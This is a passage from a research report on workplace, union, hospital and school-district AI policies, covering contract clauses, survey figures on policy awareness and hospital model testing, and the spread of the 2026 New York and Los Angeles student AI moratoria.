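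Samsung relied on its own system, Gauss, for longer. According to Nam (2026) in *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations*, its device division began allowing ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude on 12 June 2026. The chip division, where the 2023 leaks had occurred, planned to follow but had not set a date. Later that month, Lee (2026) in *OpenAI lands Samsung as major ChatGPT Enterprise customer* reported a deal with OpenAI that covers ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

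The companies imposed these bans in response to leaks and relaxed them once staff could use AI without sending secrets to a public website, which was partly due to changes suppliers made for business customers. There is no evidence here that the companies first checked how often the tools were wrong, so the end of a ban is poor evidence that an employer considers the output reliable.

Employers still impose narrower restrictions. FStech's *JP Morgan blocks Hong Kong staff from accessing Anthropic AI models* reports that Goldman Sachs had already removed Claude for its Hong Kong staff. Sources attributed Goldman's decision to a strict reading of Anthropic's terms, which forbid use of its models in Greater China. On 10 June 2026 Microsoft blocked its employees from using Anthropic's Fable 5 because it was concerned about how long Anthropic would keep their data. So a rule that looks like the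 employer's own choice can come from a supplier's contract.

### Agents that act through staff accounts

Most chatbot policies assume that a person types something in and reads what comes out. An AI agent can also take actions, such as sending an email or changing a file, before anyone has read its output. CeFPro reports that JPMorgan is deploying agents for multi-step tasks, and Samsung's purchase of Codex gives its programmers an agent too.

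Employers first reacted to agents that staff installed themselves much as they had reacted to ChatGPT. In February 2026 the South Korean internet companies Naver and Kakao restricted OpenClaw, a free agent that can operate a computer on its user's behalf, on company networks and work devices. An executive at Meta told a team to keep it off their work laptops or risk losing their jobs. Such bans don't help employees whose companies have approved an agent.

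Employers that approve AI agents have to settle questions that they could leave out of a chatbot policy. If an agent deletes a file while using an employee's login, the company's records will show that the employee deleted it. Giving the agent a separate account would make the record accurate and let the company limit what the agent can open. The employer also has to decide which actions need a person's approval. Requiring approval for each of 200 small steps would defeat the purpose of having an agent, but requiring it only at the end would be too late to stop an email the agent had already sent. Few large employers seem to have published rules this detailed.

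### AI that employers use on workers

All these rules tell workers how to use AI. Employers rarely write rules unprompted that limit their own use of AI on workers, for example to sort job applicants, score performance, set shifts or take over part of somebody's job. A ban on pasting client files into a chatbot protects the company, whereas a promise not to discipline anyone because of a software score restricts management and gives employees something to quote in a dispute. The harm from a bad score also falls mostly on the worker.

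Harvard was unusually explicit about wanting to keep its freedom to decide how it uses AI. One of its unions proposed contract language on AI in 2026, and the university rejected it. Harvard University's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead states that the university may use AI "in its sole discretion". The union can raise concerns at a joint committee, but only for discussion.

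American labour law generally requires an employer to bargain in good faith with a union over pay, hours and working conditions, but it doesn't require the employer to agree to anything. A union gets a clause on AI by giving up something else or by putting pressure on the employer, with a strike as the last resort. Nearly 15,000 nurses went on strike at three private hospital systems in New York City in January 2026, and the New York State Nurses Association listed safeguards on AI among the terms it won. Nurses have a particular interest in these terms because they may have to act on alerts from software they didn't choose.

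Unions also borrow contract language from each other. AAUP (2026), a guide from the American Association of University Professors, collects examples from other unions' contracts, including clauses that protect workers from liability connected with technology. Such clauses would address the "moral crumple zone" problem. When teachers in St. Paul, Minnesota, decided to bargain over AI, their national union sent "pages and pages and pages" of suggested wording, according to AFT's *Bargaining for the future*. Their new contract includes language on AI. The national union's president told Education Week (2026) that the subject would come up in "virtually every contract negotiation" that year.

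Many contract clauses on AI create a committee. One published by ISEA (2026), a teachers' union, requires the employer to give the committee information about its AI systems and datasets and to train committee members to question what they hear. The committee is only advisory, but the clause preserves the union's right to bargain and file grievances. Otherwise, an employer could argue that it had already met its obligations by consulting the committee.

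### Writers and actors

Hollywood's unions made AI a central issue in their 2023 strikes, which lasted 148 days for writers and 118 for actors. The writers' contract treats AI mainly as a threat to pay and credit. Writers Guild of America East's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that neither the software nor its output can take a writer's place under the contract. If a studio generates a screenplay with AI and hires a writer to improve it, it can't pay only the lower fee for a rewrite, because the contract treats the person as the first writer.

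A studio can't require a writer to use AI, and it must disclose any AI-generated material it gives the writer. Writers may choose to use AI if the studio consents and they follow its AI policies, but those policies can't override the contract.

In 2023, the union and the studios did not settle whether studios may use scripts to train AI, but the union reserved the right to argue that they may not. According to a WGA summary of the 2026 contract, which runs until May 2030, a company that licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system must notify the union, which can ask to discuss the licence and any payment to writers. The summary lists no veto or guaranteed share of the money.

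The actors' contract focuses on digital replicas, computer-made copies of a performer's voice or likeness. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), a bulletin from the actors' union, sets out the 2023 rules. A producer must normally give 48 hours' notice before scanning someone and must get consent based on a reasonably specific description of the use. The producer owns the replica but needs new consent to use it in another film.

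The 2026 contract closes several gaps in those rules. Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes the changes:

- Under the 2023 terms, a producer could use a replica during a strike if the actor had consented beforehand. Producers now can't do so wherever the use requires consent and the actor could refuse to work.
- Producers could use a replica to dub a performance into another language without asking. They will need consent for films and programmes that start shooting on or after 1 July 2027.
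- The 2023 contract had no rules on storing replicas. Producers must now limit access to people with a legitimate business need.
- A replica made from ordinary footage, without a scan, gets the same protection as one made from a scan.

The hardest negotiation concerned "synthetics", AI-generated characters that look like human actors but aren't copies of any recognisable person. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that observers expected the union to propose a payment equal to an actor's wage whenever a studio used a synthetic. Studio sources called this a non-starter because such use was still hypothetical. The two sides instead agreed that a producer must notify the union, bargain, and show that the synthetic brings "significant additional value" compared with both a human actor and a replica of one. If the producer and the union can't agree, the union can go to arbitration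 and seek damages greater than the wage an actor would have earned.

The contract doesn't define "significant additional value". The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, argues that this uncertainty will itself deter studios. He expects each dispute to take about a month, which a producer would have to fit into a shooting schedule. Such a delay could plausibly deter a low-budget series, but is less likely to deter a studio that plans its films years ahead. The first arbitrator to interpret the phrase will have considerable influence over how much protection actors have.

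Writers approved their contract with 90.38 per cent in favour, according to Writers Guild of America East's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026), and actors approved theirs with 91.4 per cent, according to Screen Daily. Both contracts last four years, which is a long time for rules about AI, and the duties to notify and discuss are there in part to help deal with uses that nobody foresaw.

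### What happened when Politico broke its contract

Politico's first union contract with its journalists, agreed in 2024, required management to give 60 days' notice and bargain before introducing AI tools that would materially affect people's jobs or could lead to layoffs. AI used in newsgathering also needed human oversight and had to meet the newsroom's ethical standards.

That August the union filed grievances over two products. One published live AI summaries of the Democratic convention, and later of the vice-presidential debate, prominently on the homepage without human editing. The other produced policy reports for subscribers that cited journalists' work but had no editorial review. According to the union's account, NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the arbitrator ruled on 26 November 2025 that Politico had given neither the required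 notice nor a chance to bargain, and that both products contained errors that fell short of newsroom standards.

Politico's leaders told Press Gazette that they respected the decision but had to "adapt quickly" to a changing industry. In May 2026, NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* announced that, after months of further talks, the company had agreed to shut down the report tool and not bring back the summaries.

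If the same promises had appeared only in a Politico policy, management could have rewritten them before the convention, and the journalists could not have gone to arbitration. The remedy was also slow, coming 21 months after the first grievances and long after readers had seen the faulty summaries. The union calls the ruling a precedent, but other American arbitrators don't have to follow it, and their decisions will depend on the wording of each contract.

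Contract language on AI therefore varies greatly in what it lets a union do:

| Agreement or proposal | What management must do | What the union can do if it objects |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard's 2026 memo | Hear concerns at a joint committee | Discuss |
| Writers, 2026, on licensing scripts for AI training | Notify the union | Ask to discuss the licence and payment |
| Politico, 2024, on new AI tools | Give 60 days' notice and bargain | Take a breach to arbitration |
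| Actors, 2026, on synthetics | Notify, bargain and show "significant additional value" | Seek damages in arbitration |
| Seattle teachers' 2026 proposal on replacing members' work | Get the union's written agreement first | Refuse |

Only the Seattle Education Association's *SEA 2026 Artificial Intelligence Proposal #1* (2026) would give the union a veto. It defines AI as any software or automated process that performs tasks typically requiring human intelligence. That definition could cover a program that draws up a timetable, which gives the district a reason to resist.

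### Works councils in Germany

German workers can have a say over AI without negotiating for that right. Employees in all but the smallest workplaces can elect a works council. The Works Constitution Act gives the council a right of co-determination over technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, so the employer can't introduce one without the council's agreement. If they can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides. Since 2021 the council has also been able to call in an expert at the employer's expense when it has to assess AI. A German company with a works council could not claim Harvard's "sole discretion" over software that scores its staff.

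A German works council's right to co-determination is weaker when workers use AI themselves. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court refused a works council's request to stop a company from letting its staff use ChatGPT. Employees used private accounts in a web browser, so the employer couldn't see what they typed, and the court found no monitoring that would require the council's agreement. A company account that records prompts is usually safer for confidential data, but it is also more likely to need that agreement.

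Few American workers have an equivalent. Only about 6 per cent of private-sector workers belong to a union, so most depend on what their employer chooses to promise and on general employment law. Unions are much stronger in public schools, which helps explain why teachers have written so many of the American proposals.

### The Massachusetts teachers' toolkit

The Massachusetts Teachers Association represents 117,000 educators. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech Campaign Toolkit* gives local unions the documents for a campaign, from a member survey to a formal demand to bargain. It includes sample contract language for school teachers, school support staff, college faculty, and other college employees.

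A local union begins by using the sample letter to ask the district for its AI policies, a list of the programs it uses or has decided to use, the data they collect, and the job titles of employees who do related work. The job titles help the union see whose work a program might replace. The letter cites the state's public-sector bargaining law, so a district can't treat it as an ordinary inquiry.

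The toolkit also contains a planning sheet from the union in Somerville, a city near Boston. The union wants an immediate pause on generative AI and AI agents until the district has agreed to contract language and student policies. It plans to argue that AI is a mandatory subject of bargaining, which the district must negotiate. A district could reply that some questions, such as what pupils should learn, are for the elected school committee to decide. The union notes that its last contract covered student learning conditions even though the district could have refused to discuss them.

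One of the association's affiliates, the Professional Staff Union, proposed contract language to protect jobs. Its *Workload Proposal 5* (2024) would have barred the University of Massachusetts from using generative AI to do work that a union member would otherwise do. Members could still have used it as an aid. For example, an adviser could have drafted an email to students with a chatbot, but the university could not have had the chatbot answer students in the adviser's place.

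For pupils' use of AI, the toolkit offers school committees three sample resolutions: a moratorium on student-facing AI, a policy for approving and using AI, and a combination of the two. The association is campaigning for a moratorium on all student-facing generative AI from preschool to the end of high school, and in its explainer it calls "AI literacy" a "Trojan Horse". Its parent union, the National Education Association, takes a milder position. Its *Sample School Board Policy on AI Issues* (2025) recognises AI's potential and sets guidelines for bringing it into schools. A Massachusetts district could therefore receive quite different templates from the two unions.

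Fairplay, a non-profit group, proposes a longer pause. Its *Model Moratorium on Generative AI Products in School* (2026) would stop schools from approving generative AI for students for five years, with two exceptions. More than 200 organisations and experts signed the accompanying letter. A school board could repeal the moratorium or one of the Massachusetts resolutions by a vote, but it would need the union's consent to drop a contract clause early.

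## Surveys of how many institutions have policies and who knows them

Published policies and contracts show what some institutions require, but they leave out institutions with no written rules, so researchers use surveys to find out how common AI rules are. They usually survey people in charge, such as a hospital's head of information technology, and sometimes survey the nurses and teachers who have to follow the rules, who give very different answers.

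### Testing in American hospitals

The fullest record comes from the American Hospital Association (2026), which invites the chief executive of every American hospital to take part in a yearly information technology survey. The person who knows most about the subject is meant to fill it in. The 2026 questionnaire covers who is accountable for evaluating AI and what share of the hospital's AI tools have been tested on local data, but not whether the hospital has a written AI policy. The question about local testing is a fair substitute, because such testing is one of the more demanding things a hospital policy can require.

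In 2023, 65 per cent of hospitals used predictive models, such as programs that warn of sepsis. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2025) describes an analysis by Paige Nong and four colleagues, who found that 61 per cent of those hospitals had tested their models locally for accuracy and 44 per cent for bias, such as more false alarms for patients of one race. Of all hospitals, therefore, about 40 per cent had tested for accuracy and 29 per cent for bias. These lower figures show how widespread testing was but don't measure how careful hospitals were, because they include hospitals that had no models to test.

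ONC, the federal office for health information technology, published much higher figures for 2024. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, 82 per cent had tested it for accuracy and 74 per cent for bias, and 79 per cent had evaluated or monitored it after launch. Most of the apparent one-year rise, 21 points for accuracy and 30 for bias, comes from a change in what the analysts counted.

The question was the same in both years. Hospitals said what share of their models they had evaluated with their own data, and could answer all, most, some, few, none or don't know. The 2024 headline figures include hospitals that tested only a few models. Nong's figures almost certainly include only those that tested most or all of them, because ONC's own 2023 results for that group are nearly identical. ONC's brief allows a like-for-like comparison:

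| Hospitals using predictive AI that had tested | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Any models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Most or all models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Any models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Most or all models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Any models after launch | Not asked | 79% |

The share of hospitals that tested any of their models hardly changed, but the share that tested most or all of them rose clearly. The surveys can't show whether monitoring after launch became more common, because the 2023 survey had no question about it.

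Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, used the same 2024 survey and got lower numbers, with 66 per cent having tested most or all models for accuracy and 53 per cent for bias. They also counted hospitals whose models run outside the electronic health record, which probably explains the difference. The two analyses agree that, of all American hospitals, about half had tested most or all of their predictive models for accuracy in 2024 and about 40 per cent for bias.

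Even these figures may overstate how carefully hospitals test AI. Only 51 per cent of hospitals responded in 2024, and although the analysts adjusted for size, ownership and similar traits, they couldn't adjust for the possibility that careful hospitals were more likely to reply. The questionnaire also sets no minimum for a test, so a hospital that checked a handful of charts could give the same answer as one that ran a program silently for months. At 21 per cent of the hospitals using predictive AI, the person who was supposed to know most about the technology answered "don't know" when asked whether it had been checked for bias.

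The kind of AI that hospitals use has also changed since 2024. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77 per cent of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the 2024 share. The most common AI tool, used by 73 per cent of hospitals, was software that writes up consultations from recordings. The 2024 testing figures don't cover this software. The association's 2026 questionnaire covers it separately, so the results should eventually show whether hospitals test it as often as they test sepsis alerts.

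### What nurses and trainee doctors know

Nearly every hospital that uses predictive AI reports having someone in charge of it. ONC found that 66 per cent of these hospitals had a committee or task force specifically for evaluating such models, and only 3 per cent said that none of the people or groups ONC listed was accountable. Nurses are much less sure that their workplaces have rules. Carter (2026), in *Workplace Policy Awareness, Training, and Supervisory Support*, surveyed 1,136 American nurses in June and early July 2026 and asked whether their workplace had a policy on using AI tools in patient care. Forty-seven per cent said yes, 32.5 per cent said no and 20.5 per cent didn't know.

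Some of the nurses who said no may well work under a policy they have never seen. Others may have thought of a rule against sharing patient data as a privacy rule rather than an AI policy. About a third of them worked outside hospitals, where AI committees may be rarer.

The sample came from a commercial panel of people who are paid to answer surveys, so its percentages don't represent all nurses. Managers and administrators made up 16 per cent of the sample, compared with 7 per cent of the national nursing workforce. Since managers are more likely to have read or helped write a policy, awareness among bedside nurses could be lower than 47 per cent.

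Awareness may be lower still among people in training. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Training*, 92 per cent of the medical students and resident doctors who responded were unaware or unsure of their medical school's AI policies, and 94 per cent were unaware or unsure of the policies at the health system where they practised. But only 49 of 347 eligible trainees responded, so the exact percentages are unreliable. Many other students may be equally unsure, since the typical large American university spreads its AI rules over half a dozen documents.

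### School districts, principals and teachers

Schools have the widest gap, which appears in two surveys from the same weeks of early 2026. For *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026), CoSN, the professional association for school district technology leaders, surveyed leaders in 607 districts. It found that 79 per cent of the districts had AI guidelines, up from 57 per cent a year earlier.

CoSN counted a district as having an AI policy even if it had only added AI to an older document, most often the acceptable-use policy, which sets general rules for school computers and networks. Only 38 per cent had written a new policy specifically on AI, twice the share in 2025. Technology companies sponsored the survey, and leaders could also reach it through a public link, so districts interested in AI may have been more likely to take part.

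Teachers gave a much less encouraging picture. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, by Ash and Senseman, reports a Gallup and Walton Family Foundation survey of 2,069 public school teachers drawn from a nationally representative panel. Only 18 per cent had received any formal guidance from school administrators on using AI in their own work, meaning a written policy or official advice. Another 48 per cent had received only informal guidance, such as a conversation or an understanding among colleagues, and 34 per cent had received none.

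Those figures include any teacher who had guidance on at least one of ten tasks. For each task, fewer than one teacher in ten had formal guidance. On grading and giving feedback, 58 per cent had no guidance of any kind. Most teachers who did have guidance said it neither encouraged nor discouraged AI, which leaves them to decide for themselves.

*AI use is on the rise but is guidance keeping pace* (eSchool News, 2026) gives results from the research institute RAND for spring 2025, when 45 per cent of principals reported AI policies and 34 per cent of teachers reported policies on AI and academic integrity. Most of the more than 1,200 principals surveyed by the Becker Friedman Institute, an economics institute at the University of Chicago, reported no written AI policy, although teachers were using generative AI in 90 per cent of schools by 2025.

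Local counts can be lower than CoSN's national one. *The State of AI in District of Columbia LEAs* (2026), by Washington's education agency, OSSE, covers the city's local education agencies, which include its charter-school operators. It found that 45 per cent had written guidance or a policy for staff and 34 per cent had one for students. By contrast, the policies that Britten collected were mostly for students.

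### Why leaders and staff give different answers

The surveys disagree partly because their questions differ. Suppose a district's handbook forbids pupils to hand in essays written by a chatbot. Its technology leader can truthfully tell CoSN that the district has AI guidelines, even if a teacher there truthfully tells Gallup that she has received no formal guidance on whether she may use a chatbot to mark those essays. Such cases are probably common, because only 22 per cent of the policies in Britten's collection explicitly addressed both students and staff.

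Another difference is that CoSN counts districts, giving one with 500 pupils the same weight as one with 100,000, while Gallup counts teachers, who mostly work in the larger districts. This could explain the gap only if large districts were less likely than small ones to have guidelines. In Virginia the opposite seems to be true, since hardly any rural districts have a formal AI policy.

A rough calculation suggests that wording and weighting can't explain the whole gap between the district and teacher figures. Suppose 38 per cent of teachers work in districts with a new AI policy. Even if the 18 per cent of teachers with formal guidance all worked in those districts, they would make up fewer than half of the teachers there. Using CoSN's broader figure of 79 per cent for districts with guidelines, they would make up fewer than a quarter. The assumption that teachers are spread this way is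 crude, but it would have to be badly wrong for most of these documents to have reached most teachers.

The most likely remaining explanation is that nobody passed the policy on properly. A superintendent who spent months getting an AI policy through the school board will remember it, but a teacher may have received it as a link in a start-of-term email, among other notices. Passing it on properly takes staff time, and 58 per cent of the districts in CoSN's survey said they had too few people to support the technology used in teaching. Hospitals have a similar problem reaching nurses who work nights or come from an agency.

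Leaders also have a reason to overreport policies. A technology director who says the district has no AI guidelines is admitting to a gap in his own work, so he may answer yes when he has only a half-finished draft. Staff can underreport policies because they forget a document they once clicked through. None of these surveys questioned leaders and staff at the same institutions, so researchers can't tell whether staff who report no policy lack one or have forgotten it.

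An institution can show an accreditor a policy that its staff have never seen, and perhaps rely on it when disciplining someone. But that policy can't guide a teacher who is deciding whether to paste a pupil's special-education plan into a chatbot. For that decision, the share of teachers who have received guidelines (18 per cent) matters more than the share of districts that have them (79 per cent).

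### Employers and shadow AI

Figures for employers in general are less precise, partly because many of the surveys come from companies that sell AI or software to control it. In one of the larger academic surveys, researchers at the University of Melbourne worked with the consultancy KPMG to question about 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Only about two in five employees said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI, yet nearly half admitted to using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies. Some of them were presumably thinking of older rules, such as those on confidential data. KPMG also advises companies on AI, and the answers are now nearly two years old.

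Shadow AI is hard to measure even in a well-designed survey. Employees have to admit to something that could get them fired, and an employer that monitors its network won't see what they do on their phones. If an employer has no list of approved tools, it isn't clear which uses count as unapproved.

The nurse survey shows how far the available numbers are from a real estimate. Carter found that 65 per cent of nurses had used a tool such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for work in the past year, but did not ask whether the workplace had approved it. Some of those nurses were surely using a version their hospital had bought. Answers about AI use are also unreliable. A third of the nurses who reported no work use in the past year said elsewhere in the survey that they used generative AI for clinical tasks at least occasionally. Carter points out that the question about clinical tasks had no time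 limit, so some nurses might have been thinking of earlier use, but that can't easily explain the 40 who said they used it weekly or daily.

Carter cites a survey of more than 1,000 general practitioners in Britain, 20 per cent of whom were using generative AI in clinical practice a year after ChatGPT's release. They had no formal guidance, so much of this was probably shadow use.

Swedish doctors have explained why they use unapproved AI tools. *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026) analysed written answers from 357 physicians who already used AI at work in the winter of 2023–24. The researchers had not planned to study unapproved tools, but while sorting the answers they noticed that doctors were describing ChatGPT on personal accounts and private devices, so they restarted the analysis to focus on that. The study can't show how common the practice is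 because it excluded doctors who didn't use AI and never asked directly about approval.

The doctors consulted chatbots about diagnoses and rare diseases as they would a colleague, and used them for patient letters and documentation and to keep up with research. Some used them out of curiosity. Many said the tools made up for something the hospital's own systems lacked. Petersson and colleagues argue that a ban alone won't be enough, since the need remains. The researchers class clinical use as unauthorised by law as well as by the hospital, because chatbots such as ChatGPT have not passed the checks that EU law requires of medical devices. That would make this kind of shadow AI more serious in Sweden than a breach of an office policy.

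### Richer and poorer institutions

Poorer schools have had less guidance on AI from the start. In a RAND survey from the 2023–24 school year, 13 per cent of principals in the highest-poverty schools reported having guidance, compared with 25 per cent in the lowest-poverty schools. RAND also projected, according to Education Week, that nearly all low-poverty districts would have trained teachers on AI by autumn 2025, but only about six in ten high-poverty districts would have done so. In 2026, Ash and Senseman found that teachers in higher-income schools were still somewhat more likely to receive guidance, though most of it was informal.

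Money is only part of the reason. Melissa Diliberti of RAND told Education Week that staff in low-poverty districts can more often spare the time and money to try out AI tools and learn to use them well. Her colleague Julia Kaufman added that teachers and principals in high-poverty schools use AI less, so their administrators feel less need to write policies. If so, some of these districts may write them once more teachers start using the tools.

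For hospitals, belonging to a larger organisation matters more than size. In 2024, 65 per cent of small hospitals that used predictive AI had tested most or all of it for accuracy, compared with 74 per cent of large ones. The difference between independent hospitals and members of multi-hospital systems was far greater, and ONC's figures show it growing:

| Tested most or all predictive models | 2023 | 2024 |
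|---|---|---|
| For accuracy, hospitals in a system | 66% | 76% |
| For accuracy, independent hospitals | 44% | 41% |
| For bias, hospitals in a system | 46% | 62% |
| For bias, independent hospitals | 30% | 31% |

Nearly all the progress between the two years was therefore in hospital systems. A system can share a few data scientists among twenty hospitals, while an independent hospital has to hire its own or do without. But the survey's wording also makes systems look better, because a hospital can count tests on data from anywhere in its "hospital or health system". A sepsis program tested at a city teaching hospital could count as locally tested at a rural hospital in the same chain, even if it works much worse there.

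Nong told the University of Minnesota that many better-funded hospitals can design models for their own patients and evaluate them in-house, while those with fewer resources buy models "off the shelf". So the hospitals least able to test a model are often using one built for other patients.

Generative AI may make this worse, because it is easier for a small hospital to start using. After adjusting for other differences, Richwine and colleagues found that critical access hospitals were 8 percentage points less likely than others to use predictive AI in 2025, but no less likely to use generative AI. A hospital with 20 beds can buy a note-writing program without anyone on staff who knows how to test it. Everson and colleagues found that by 2024, 28 per cent of hospitals that used predictive models without consistently testing or monitoring them had already added generative AI to their patient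 records.

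## Adoption records and how policies spread

Adoption records are dated lists of the institutions that adopted, changed or dropped a rule. A survey can show that more school districts have AI rules this year than last, but researchers need adoption records to find out which district moved first and whether the others were following it. American school districts have unusually public records because elected boards govern most districts and local reporters cover the disputes. The two largest districts have each restricted student AI twice.

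### New York and Los Angeles from 2022 to 2026

Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022, within weeks of its release, and New York City blocked it on school devices and networks in January 2023. Seattle, Baltimore, Oakland and other districts soon did the same, according to *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026).

Both cities changed course within a year. In May 2023 New York's schools chancellor, David Banks, was ready to "embrace" ChatGPT's potential, and by August the Los Angeles superintendent was looking into a more permissive policy. Los Angeles later let students aged 13 and over use approved tools once they had taken a digital citizenship course and reviewed the district's rules (Merod, 2026, *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools*).

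New York's school district proposed its own guidelines in March 2026. The draft sorted uses of AI by risk, like a traffic light, and put nearly all student use in the yellow category, which left the decision to individual teachers. Most universities had also left the decision to individual teachers, without much trouble, but New York parents campaigned against it. In June the district delayed the guidelines, and the new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted that the draft had "missed the mark". The district also paused software purchases over the summer.

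*NYC’s DOE AI Ban?* (Hidalgo, 2026) credits parents for the district's change of policy. A majority of the City Council had already endorsed a pause, and the founder of Parents for A.I. Caution told *The New York Times* that the new policy existed because parents had spoken out. The order of events supports that claim, although campaigners naturally take credit for a victory. The district published a permissive draft, met organised opposition and reversed itself within six months.

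On 2 September 2026, New York and Los Angeles both announced moratoria for the 2026–27 school year. Hidalgo describes New York's in detail, and Merod gives the Los Angeles district's account of its own. *Three Years to Adopt, One Summer to Undo* (2026), from the commentary blog SmarterArticles, adds that Los Angeles teachers kept their access.

| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils covered | Nearly 600,000, from classes for two-year-olds to eighth grade | About 378,000, in all grades |
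| High schools | Up to 50,000 students may try five vetted tools | No student access |
| Exemptions | Include assistive technology, multilingual learners and some approved programs | None announced for particular grades |
| Teachers | May plan lessons with AI but not grade with it | Keep access |
| Next step | A commission reports back | A committee recommends safeguards |

LAist's *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (2026) reports that the Los Angeles announcement surprised parents and even the school board. Members of a parents' group, Schools Beyond Screens, had come to a committee meeting that day to ask for restrictions and had to revise their speeches as they gave them, including one speaker who began "We are asking" and then changed it to thanks.

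The shared date is less of a coincidence than it looks. The Los Angeles district told Wickham (2026, *AI restrictions spread as K-12 school year begins*) that it had restricted students' access since the start of the school year, before New York's announcement, so its officials weren't reacting to that announcement. They could still have been following New York's dispute, which had been public since the spring. Officials in both cities also had a foreign example, because Norway had restricted AI in primary schools three months before New York did.

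### Which districts followed

The clearest later case is Frederick County, Maryland, where the school board voted 6–1 on 7 October to ban student use of AI from pre-kindergarten to twelfth grade (Rajaee, 2026, *Frederick County School Board votes to ban AI use*). The board first considered a ban only for younger pupils, as in New York, then extended it through high school, as in Los Angeles.

Frederick also had a local dispute over AI. TechSpot's *School district makes dramatic U-turn on AI, banning it across all grades* (2026) reports that the district had begun letting middle and high school students use Google Gemini, with a teacher's permission, only weeks earlier. A board member complained that nobody had warned parents, and teachers had no way to turn Gemini off on students' devices. The board might have voted for a ban that autumn even if New York had kept its traffic-light policy.

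Anne Arundel County, also in Maryland, had not decided by mid-November. *Anne Arundel parents, teachers urge school board to restrict AI* (Calefati, 2026) reports that in October the county's school board discussed a draft that would direct the district to set conditions and limits on student use, while parents and teachers pressed for tighter restrictions. The superintendent then held community meetings before making a recommendation. Parents were divided, as the title of Calefati's *Ban it or embrace it?* (2026) suggests. *Baltimore parents, teachers join national push to ban AI in schools* (Lora, 2026) reports that members of Schools Beyond Screens in Baltimore were pressing the city's schools to change their technology policy by 1 December.

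Maryland's three disputes within two months didn't necessarily spread from New York, because the state's districts already faced an autumn deadline to set AI policies. WTOP News reported the deadline in *Maryland school districts face fall deadline to set AI policies* (2026), two months before either city announced its moratorium. The deadline can explain why Maryland boards took up AI when they did, but not why Frederick chose a ban over a permissive policy. The two big cities could have had some influence on that choice.

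Districts that considered a ban and rejected it are harder to find than those that adopted one. A board that votes to keep its old rules seldom makes the national news, and a superintendent who decides against a ban may leave no public record. A list compiled from headlines will therefore make bans look more likely to spread than they are. Merod (2026), in *A summer of AI bans in schools*, reports that some education-technology experts feared the bans would spread across the country. By early December, the evidence of this was thin. Among the country's about 13,000 districts, there was one clear case in Maryland, with active campaigns elsewhere. Mills Rodrigo describes the two cities as more restrictive than the vast majority of their peers.

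### Templates, networks and campaigns

Many districts base their policies on templates from state school boards associations. The Minnesota School Boards Association's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a detailed example. It has a blank at the top for the date of adoption, so a board could fill in the date and adopt the policy in a single meeting.

The Minnesota template allows only "highly restricted, teacher-mediated" AI use up to fifth grade, then a structured introduction in grades six to eight and broader access in high school. It also directs the superintendent to name an AI coordinator and appoint an AI committee that includes parents and students. For districts without enough staff for a committee, notes in brackets suggest sharing the work with other districts or a regional organisation. A district that adopts the template therefore takes on an administrative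 structure as well as a set of rules, at least on paper.

The New Jersey School Boards Association (NJSBA) offers a model policy that boards can adopt or adapt. Its reasons for having a policy include privacy, academic integrity and protecting districts from legal risk. Edelman described how personnel advisers promised employers that grievance procedures would offer similar legal protection, so a researcher testing legal endogeneity in schools could start with school boards associations.

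Both associations assume that schools will use AI. Minnesota's template authorises staff to let students use it within limits, so a board that adopts the text unchanged has ruled out a general ban, perhaps without debating one. Campaigners circulate templates based on the opposite assumption, such as Fairplay's five-year moratorium and the Massachusetts teachers' sample resolutions. A district's policy may depend partly on which document reaches its board first.

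Organised parents can also spread a demand between districts whose officials have no contact with each other. Schools Beyond Screens was active in Los Angeles in September and in Baltimore by December. New York had the AI Moratorium Coalition, a group of teachers, students and parents. Some members belonged to a caucus of the city's teachers' union, and one of them, a third-grade teacher, told Mills Rodrigo that he was surprised at how quickly the movement had grown. Campaigners can also use one city's decision as an argument in the next. A parent in Los Angeles thanked the district for "setting an example".

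Policies also spread less visibly through professional networks. School technology directors meet through associations such as CoSN, and hospital managers can take contract terms from CHAI's playbooks. Law firms also supply policies to employers and school boards, but these are hard to trace because private employers rarely publish their rules or say who drafted them. Union templates are easier to trace because the resulting contract language often becomes public.

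In a large system, one decision can reach many institutions at once. The State University of New York has 64 campuses, and its central administration added the ethical use of AI to the information-literacy requirement for undergraduates from autumn 2026. An adoption record could show this as 64 campuses acting together, although only one body made the decision. The same problem arises where a state orders every district to have a policy and offers a model policy, as Ohio does. Researchers who count each campus or district separately will find a sudden rise in adoption and may mistake it for imitation.

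### Telling copying from a common cause

New York and Los Angeles may have acted at the same time for several reasons. Officials in one city may have copied those in the other. Both cities may have been responding to the same national worries about screen time, children's mental health and AI features that vendors had added to classroom software. Or campaigners in the two cities may have exchanged ideas, even if the officials never did.

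Merod traces the push in each city to local groups of parents, teachers and community members, which makes direct copying less necessary as an explanation, though still possible. Officials under local pressure may give way more easily once they know that another large district is wavering, as in a threshold model. Two cities are too few to show what either would have done without the other.

With several hundred districts, researchers can use an event-history model. It estimates the chance that a district adopts a policy in a given month if it hasn't already done so. This chance is called the hazard, h, and a common version of the model is

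ln(h / (1 − h)) = a(t) + bN + cX

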